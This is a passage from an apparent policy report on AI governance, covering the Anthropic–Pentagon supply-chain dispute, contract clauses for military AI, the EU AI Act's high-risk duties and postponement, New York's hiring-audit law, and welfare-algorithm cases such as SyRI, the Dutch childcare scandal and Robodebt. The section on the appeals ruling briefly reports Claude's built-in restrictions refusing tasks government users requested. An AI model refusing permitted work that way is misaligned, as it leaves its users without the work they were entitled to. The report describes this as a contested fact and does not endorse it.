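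Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit particular operations and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. A limit that both sides agree in advance is different from a veto over each operation. The phone call made the limit look more like a veto, and a commander could have planned around a flat prohibition more easily. The Pentagon could also avoid the limits by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The democratic argument therefore supports ending the contract much better than it supports a ban on doing business with Anthropic.

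The companies and their employees argue that the law leaves gaps. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and purchased personal data is a clear example. His argument about weapons was mainly that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is closer to a manufacturer's safety warning than to a view about military policy.

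An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried that contracts allowing use for any lawful purpose set a precedent that would be hard to reverse once more capable systems exist.

Anthropic had support from inside and outside the industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on its side from OpenAI and Google employees, former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, and 149 former judges. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also asked to support the company in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

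The government has the better argument about who should decide, but that argument assumes that elected representatives have made a decision. In late April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. One proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, was a "five-second rule" to give an operator at least a little time to think before approving an attack. Until Congress acts, a contract that allows "any lawful use" also allows uses that lawmakers did not foresee and so never prohibited.

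### Two rulings on the same refusal

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the two laws behind it must be challenged in different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". It is hard to see why he would want a deal with a company he believed might sabotage the military's software.

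On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an AI model shutting down during an operation.

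Lin had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem. If the majority had incidents like that in mind, those incidents are weak evidence about the models the military used.

The two laws also define the risk differently. The law Lin applied covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage and anything that would "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, a supplier's motives are irrelevant.

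Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor is a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If her warning is correct, a supplier that negotiates a stronger limit also gives the Pentagon a stronger reason to exclude it. A supplier whose contract has vague limits and no means of enforcing them would be safer. Other companies can see the risk of insisting on stronger limits, because Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

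On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He noted that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a court victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits. The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on limits, and no court has ordered the Pentagon to accept any. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to the official quoted by Constantin.

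### Wording that would bind

The table sets Google's reported wording beside invented clauses that would be much easier to enforce.

| What the contract needs | Google's reported wording | A clause that would bind |
|---|---|---|
| A duty | "Should not be used for" | "The department must not use the model for the following purposes." |
| A recognisable breach | "Domestic mass surveillance" | "Profiling more than 100 people in the United States without a warrant, including from purchased data." |
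| A test of human control | "Appropriate human oversight and control" | "A trained operator approves each target after seeing the evidence for it." |
| Evidence | None reported | "An inspector with security clearance, whom both parties accept, checks the usage records every three months." |
| Someone to rule | None reported; Google has no veto | "An arbitrator with security clearance decides any dispute within ten days." |
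| A remedy | None reported | "The department stops a prohibited use at once. After a second breach, the supplier may end the contract on 90 days' notice." |
| Priority over other clauses | Google must adjust filters on request | "No request to change a safeguard may permit a prohibited use." |

The contract needs a remedy beyond ordinary damages, which compensate a party for its own losses. If the intelligence office compiled its list of protesters, the supplier would probably lose no money, so a court might award it nothing. The right to end the contract is a remedy the supplier can use, if it is willing to lose the income.

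The arbitrator and the notice period also address much of the government's worry about a sudden shutdown. The model would keep running while the arbitrator considered a dispute, and the Pentagon would have three months to replace it after a serious dispute. But a prohibited use might continue for ten days, which is a long time for an autonomous weapon. The parties might therefore want to build a requirement for the operator's approval into the software and test it before deployment.

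The protesters would still have no legal claim under most such contracts, and they would depend on the supplier to enforce the limits, though it might prefer to keep its customer. Publishing the limits would help a little, because journalists and members of Congress could compare them with what they learn from other sources. Publishing a ban on profiling would not reveal any military operation.

Good drafting also can't make the Pentagon accept a contract. Hegseth has instructed officials to insist on "any lawful use", and Nolan reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to terms similar to OpenAI's and Google's. A European company would also have to rely on its contract, because the EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The hospital is in a much stronger position than any of these suppliers because it is the customer. It can put all seven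 elements in its draft contract and buy from whichever supplier accepts them.

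## Making duties binding by law

Unlike the hospital, a welfare applicant has nothing to bargain with and takes no part in the negotiations between the city and its supplier. She depends mostly on legislators for protection that applies whatever the two parties agree.

### Legal protection by design

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that building ethical values into a system leaves out much of what makes law protective. Moraes builds on her argument, arguing that Ethics by Design is unenforceable and lacks closure, meaning a final answer to a dispute. A city's ethics board can argue for years about whether a screening system is fair, but a court's decision binds even people who still think it is wrong.

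Hildebrandt's alternative is legal protection by design, which means building a system so that people can use their legal rights against it. For a benefits system, Moraes lists logs, audit trails and meaningful human oversight. These features provide evidence for settling disputes. If the city recorded which characteristics raised an applicant's score, a judge can find out whether the flag was unlawful. Without that record, her right to a hearing protects her much less.

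Hildebrandt distinguishes legal protection by design from "legal by design", where engineers turn a legal rule into code that enforces it automatically. Suppose the rules let a city suspend payments when an applicant hasn't sent a document within 14 days. The code would stop the payments on day 15 even if the applicant was in intensive care. Under legal protection by design, an official could make an exception, and a court could review a refusal to make one.

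Moraes's own example shows how much work remains after the design stage. Websites display cookie banners so that visitors can exercise their right under data protection law to refuse tracking. But many companies designed banners that steer visitors into accepting, and regulators in France, the UK and Brazil had to issue guidance on telling good banners from bad ones. Moraes concludes that code always needs institutions to support it.

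That conclusion also limits the contrast between law and ethics. A judge deciding whether human oversight was "effective" faces much the same question as the ethics board, and two courts may answer it differently until a higher court rules. Enforcement also requires someone to bring the case, a regulator with enough staff to investigate it, and legislators who leave the rules in force. Without the money or the will to enforce it, a statute does little more for the applicant than a principle would.

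### What became of the seven requirements

Most governments responded to AI with guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules, as Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, points out. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, five years after the Commission's expert group published its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Legislators turned parts of most of them into duties for high-risk systems:

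| Expert group's requirement | Main duties for high-risk systems | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can override or stop the system (Article 14); the deployer assigns competent staff (Article 26) | The wider aim of supporting people's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Little |
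| Privacy and data governance | Quality of data (Article 10), alongside data protection law | Little |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions for use (Articles 11 to 13); deployers tell the people affected (Article 26) | Much of it for systems outside the high-risk category |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) | Diverse development teams and a say for those affected |
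| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Quality management and record-keeping (Articles 17 and 18) | Outside audits, for most systems |

These articles are legally binding, but they are not always more specific than the principles. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a triage system must be able to disregard its output and must stay aware that they may trust it too much. The hospital still has to decide to give a nurse five minutes to check the output. Under Article 10, a provider must look for bias in its data and reduce it, but legislators didn't say which error rates should be equal, so Amsterdam would still have had to choose between fairness measures.

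Societal and environmental well-being lost the most in the move to binding law. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which isn't binding, describes it as covering long-term effects on "the individual, society and democracy". Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover the expert group's guidelines, environmental sustainability, inclusive design and effects on vulnerable people. A provider that signs no code can train its screening model with ten times the necessary electricity without breaching any of the requirements for high-risk systems. It also doesn't have to find out whether its system makes residents less willing to deal with the city.

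In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an Article 4a that would have put general principles, including social and environmental well-being, into the binding text for every AI system. The final Act has no such article. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, considers it a weakness that the law centres on managing risk instead of on principles written for AI. He also acknowledges that the proposed principles were often vague and overlapped with existing law. Parliament's version required only "best efforts" from companies, which a regulator would have struggled to enforce, so dropping the article probably mattered less than it seems. An article would still have given judges a stronger basis than a recital for reading the other duties broadly.

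### How a system becomes high-risk

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the latest amendments, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Many medical devices qualify this way. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, border control, decisions about public benefits and emergency patient triage. Triage software could qualify both ways if it is also a medical device, and its provider would then follow the assessment procedure for medical devices.

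A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still declare that it isn't high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
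- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Software that sorts a welfare office's incoming post by document type would probably meet the first condition. But the exemption is never available for profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their economic situation or reliability. Smart Check scored applicants from their personal data, so it would almost certainly have counted as profiling and been ineligible for the exemption, even if a supplier argued that it only did preparatory work because staff investigated and decided.

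Nobody has to approve an exemption. The provider writes down its reasons, registers the system in an EU database and shows the reasons to an authority that asks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that the provider no longer has to include in the registration a short summary of why it considers the system safe enough. A journalist can see that the provider claimed an exemption, and on which condition, but not the provider's reasons.

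### What providers and deployers must do

The provider has the longer list of duties. It must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, have the system assessed before sale, put a CE mark on it and correct it if it turns out not to comply. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces these duties along with the deployer's. A city or hospital that deploys a high-risk system must, among other things:

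- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it seems to present a risk
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them

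Public authorities must also not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. The hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the triage software, substantially modifies it, or uses a general chatbot to rank emergency patients, which changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The original supplier must then normally cooperate and share documentation, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Amsterdam had its own model built and used it under its own name, so it would have been both provider and deployer.

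### Conformity assessment and standards

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the requirements. For regulated products, this is part of the assessment that product law already requires, often by a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a government). For almost every use in Annex III, including welfare and hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body.

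Moraes treats conformity assessment as a source of closure, which seems too generous when providers assess their own systems. If the supplier of a welfare system concludes that its data is representative, that conclusion binds nobody else. Closure comes only if an authority asks for the documentation and rules on it.

The requirements are also broad, such as the duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. An authority that disagrees has to show why. Providers can comply without standards, but they then have to defend every choice themselves. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised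 standards. Under the amended Act, those standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission) must cover all of the requirements for high-risk AI as well.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. It can help a provider organise its work, but the standards on the system's data, accuracy and oversight are still unfinished.

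Mantelero doubts that standards bodies should do this at all, because they are poorly suited to deal with fundamental rights. A committee of engineers can sensibly specify how to measure a false positive rate. But how large a difference in that rate between ethnic groups is acceptable is a political decision, and few of the people affected will know that the committee exists.

### Supervision and fines

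Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, investigate, and order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality institutes, can obtain a system's documentation through these authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system, so a large developer doesn't have to deal with 27 different authorities.

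A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For large companies the maximum is the higher figure, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small firms it is the lower figure, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million, down from €15 million.

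The city in the welfare example might pay no fine, because each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. The threat of a fine therefore works best on commercial suppliers. For a city, an order to stop using the system is probably the more serious sanction.

### The position in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those dates.

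| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring; a duty to build up staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; national supervision |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including telling people when they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
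| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A company that sells even one licence for its hiring software in November 2027 can go on selling that version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, so a city that launched a welfare algorithm this month could run it for more than three and a half years before those duties applied.

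Even classification is still partly provisional. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on it, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It released drafts on 19 May, according to the law firm Arendt. In September, the Commission's help page, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to the draft. Another firm, Arthur Cox, advises that the drafts are a useful early sign of how the Commission will read the law, though the Commission may revise them.

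Meanwhile, a deployer still has to comply with data protection law, discrimination law and the rules of its own sector, such as those on medical devices. Under the Digital Omnibus, deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if no other data will do, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. This makes it harder for a city to claim that privacy law prevents it from testing for discrimination.

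For the rest, the Act itself is probably the best guide. The city can treat Articles 9 to 15 as a draft specification, ask bidders which requirements their product already meets, and put the answers in the contract. It should also require the supplier to meet the full duties by December 2027, whether or not the older version is exempt. The city's own duties need even less preparation, because it can tell applicants about the system, keep the logs and name a competent person to oversee the system without waiting for anyone.

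### Whether the delay was justified

The argument for the delay is that companies could not reasonably comply with rules whose details didn't exist. Lawmakers cited the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than they had expected. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already warned that standards had to come before the duties, as an earlier version of the European Parliament's (2025) note reported. Without standards, a careful provider might have paid for an assessment in 2026 and then had to redo it once they arrived, and 27 countries might have interpreted "appropriate" differently. Banks were among those who welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

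The delay fits a pattern Mantelero describes. Legislators often regulate a new technology lightly and accept some harm in exchange for investment, then tighten the rules once safety is cheaper. They did this with steam power and later with internet companies. But the people harmed in the lenient years seldom gain from the investment, and better rules in 2030 will do little for a welfare applicant wrongly flagged in 2027.

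Consumer groups object that the amendment weakened protection as well as postponing it, while industry associations called it a missed opportunity to cut more, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that the core requirements survived, but some of the changes are substantive. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the main regime and into its own safety law. They also softened the duty on staff training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to ensure that it is sufficient.

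The missing standards justify a delay for providers much better than for deployers. A deployer doesn't need a European standard to tell an applicant that an algorithm helped select her, or to keep logs for six months. Some of a deployer's duties do depend on the provider, since a deployer can't follow instructions that the provider hasn't written. Lawmakers could have postponed only those duties and started the others in August 2026, but they postponed the whole block.

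EU lawmakers chose fixed dates this time, and told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready "in due time". If it doesn't, the same argument for delay will apply in 2027. Companies that prepared early have now seen others benefit from waiting, so some may reasonably bet on a second postponement.

### South Korea, the United States and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, which formally puts the country ahead of the EU. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and public services. Operators must manage risks, be able to explain results, arrange human oversight and keep records. As in the EU, companies first judge whether their own systems qualify, although they can ask the science ministry to confirm. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose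 fines for at least the first year. That amount would be trivial for a large bank, so the law relies more on officials' power to order corrections.

The United States has no general law on high-risk AI. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the EU's duties before deployment with the American reliance on sector laws that mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The paper also covers China, which makes companies register certain algorithms with the state. The American approach leaves large gaps, but some of the older laws are strong. For example, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the main reasons, whatever software it used. That duty already applies, while European welfare applicants are still waiting for the AI Act's protections.

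Federal agencies have separate rules for their own AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires them to test high-impact systems, assess their effects and provide human oversight. But agencies can waive these steps, and the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce them. A president can also withdraw such rules quickly, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with his predecessor's main order on AI.

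States have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before any of its duties applied. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company operating in several states has to check which version of each law is in force and cannot assume that version will last.

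The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to offer remedies. But signing doesn't bind a state to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then only for the states that have ratified. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies and may exclude national security. A welfare applicant could not sue under the convention in any court and would depend on her own country's legislation, so it is closer to a commitment between governments than to the AI Act.

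### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes binding and specific duties, but enforcement, which began in July 2023, has been weak. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it passes 200 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The employer has to publish that figure but, under this law, doesn't have to improve it. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. A year of daily unlawful use could cost an employer around $550,000, enough for most companies to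 take the law seriously if they expect it to be enforced.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports, covering under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may be ignoring the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may not use such a tool. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. The students may also have missed some documents, though a notice doesn't help candidates who can't find it.

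In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff failed to direct 75% of them to the right place. Complaints would probably have been rare even if staff had directed every call correctly, because rejected candidates who never received a notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them.

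The law could have avoided part of this problem by requiring every employer that screens candidates with software to declare it, including those that consider their tool exempt. The EU's exemption for providers also lets companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, but those that claim it must register the system. European regulators will at least have a list of companies to question, though they will need enough staff to do it.

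## Getting a remedy when a system does harm

A job candidate in New York who never learns that software rejected her can't complain about it, and even one who does learn has a long way to go. To get a remedy, a harmed person usually has to:

1. learn that an organisation used an AI system in her case
2. obtain the reasons for the decision
3. find a legal rule that the organisation broke
4. prove that she suffered harm and that the breach caused it
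5. persuade someone with authority to reverse the decision or order compensation

People drop out at every step. If a system wrongs 1,000 people and 60% of those who reach each of the five steps complete it, only about 78 get a remedy.

### Learning about the system and obtaining reasons

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a woman who applies for a loan on a bank's website and is automatically refused. She can't see why the bank refused her, or whether it refuses women more often than men. An expert may not be able to tell her either, because trade or state secrecy can hide the details.

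Journalists and lawyers are often better placed than the people affected to find out how a system treats different groups. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) describes how reporters obtained information about Rotterdam's welfare fraud model from the city and tested the model on anonymised data. The model rated a non-Dutch mother with money problems among the highest risks, and higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch. No mother could have learned this from the letter she received about her own case. The paper also lists a system used to detect student grant fraud. In 2023 a group of lawyers reported that 97% of 397 clients accused of this fraud had a migration background. These clients were not a random sample of accused students, but the figure gave others a good reason to investigate.

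In the EU, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If it made a decision about them by solely automated means, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right fairly generously. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information. But a city whose investigators reconsider every flag could still argue that they don't draw strongly on the score.

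Article 86 of the AI Act largely avoids that argument, because it also covers decisions a person makes with help from a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't extend to AI in critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A welfare applicant whom the city investigated and then paid might have to argue about whether the investigation counts as such a decision. She probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027 anyway, because it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system.

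Until then, an ethics framework may help her somewhat. If the city has publicly adopted the OECD principles, she can quote the line about giving people information that lets them challenge an output. An ombudsman can also ask the city why it ignored its own policy, though the city can still refuse.

### SyRI and the right to privacy

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government data to find people worth investigating for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing and past penalties. The government could write a "risk report" about anyone who scored above a cut-off and keep it for two years. It announced each project in the official gazette, but had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or written a report about them.

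In March 2018, a coalition sued the Dutch state over SyRI. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit recipients and two authors, and the trade union federation FNV joined later. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled the two authors' claims inadmissible because they couldn't show that SyRI had used data about them, and the council's because it had no legal personality. The other organisations could continue because Dutch law lets them sue for a general interest or for a group of people. If only individuals had been able to sue, the government's secrecy might have protected SyRI from any review.

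The claim relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Government interference with this right must have a basis in law, pursue a listed aim such as the country's economic well-being, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and an urgent need. They also rejected the argument that the state had to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

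The state lost on proportionality, mainly because of its secrecy. Its lawyers described the model as a simple decision tree, but the state wouldn't disclose the risk indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't check that description, and found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. They didn't find that it had done so, but they held it against the state that the model's secrecy prevented anyone from verifying whether the safeguards against this were sufficient. If claimants had needed to prove that the model discriminated, they would almost certainly have lost.

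The judges also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that was excluded. Each agency decided for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole. The state had carried out a data protection impact assessment when it drafted the law, but not for each of the five later projects.

The court declared that SyRI's legal basis had no binding effect for the organisations and the people they represented, and the government didn't appeal. According to the American Society of International Law, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty called the judgment a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. The judgment did less for people SyRI had already flagged, because the court refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data, and nobody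 received compensation. The court also accepted that risk profiling doesn't always violate Article 8, so it might have upheld a more open system.

The judges decided the case on transparency, a principle on almost every list of ethical principles. But it bound the state because they took it from data protection law, which they used to interpret Article 8.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

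Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks how much they were entitled to. For years its benefits office demanded back a whole year's benefit when parents had made small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. It accused many of them of intent or gross negligence, which usually meant they couldn't get a normal payment plan. The office used a risk model to help select applications for checking, and for several years one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

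Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a mother whose debts grew as the office reclaimed benefits for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. The office recovered some of the money by withholding her later childcare benefit and her housing, health care and child allowances, so each new repayment demand reduced the income she needed to pay the earlier ones.

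Parents could object and appeal, and many did. The benefits office read the law as requiring full repayment however small the mistake, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Until then, a parent with good evidence could take every legal step on time and still lose. Others had trouble starting because the office didn't clearly explain what they had done wrong or give them their complete files.

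Warnings from inside the government didn't help either. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that year. Many politicians wanted strict enforcement after an earlier fraud scandal.

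Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws drew public attention to the affair using documents and parents' accounts, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, officials, the legislature and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

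The risk model made the injustice worse by selecting some groups of parents more often. But removing nationality from the model would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, and parents whom the office selected at random would still have faced ruinous debts. An ethics review of the algorithm alone could therefore have missed most of the harm.

By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion. A little over €1.7 billion of that went to the minimum payments and full assessments, and the rest went to other parts of the operation, such as debt relief, support and administration. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000 after a full assessment, and the average was about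 €40,400. A third of the recognised victims (14,805) had failed the government's initial quick check.

Court orders have often failed to speed up decisions. Judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. It can owe parents a penalty for each delay, but the penalties don't give it more staff.

Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for compensation, warned in September 2026 that the government might miss its target of making an offer to every parent entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. Parents can get an offer in about a month through the ministry's online service, but four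 in five choose the foundation, where the process takes about three times as long but they can tell their story. Perhaps many of them want to be heard after years in which the authorities didn't listen.

A fixed minimum payment avoids some of these delays, but it gives the same sum to people with very different losses. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that press reports about possible overcompensation rightly raised questions in parliament. The alternative is to investigate every family's losses, the part of the operation now behind schedule.

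On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother described above because it had breached an unwritten duty of care. The state had also broken the rules on childcare benefit, but that didn't make it liable to the children, since those rules protect the parents who apply. The judges found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required officials to consider the children's interests, and that officials could have foreseen that eight years of reclaiming money would impoverish the family. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling doesn't cover every victim's children. It has yet to decide how much the state must pay. On 3 December, three members of parliament put questions to the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

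### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to calculate welfare debts. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The government took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the average with what they had reported. If the average was higher and the person couldn't explain the difference, the government could send them a debt notice.

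Suppose a student earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported earning nothing. Her annual income was A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$800 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. To disprove this, she might need payslips from an employer that had closed several years earlier.

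The calculation was legally flawed because Australian law based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The scheme also made recipients disprove debts that the government should have proved. When approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many recipients don't have a stable income, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

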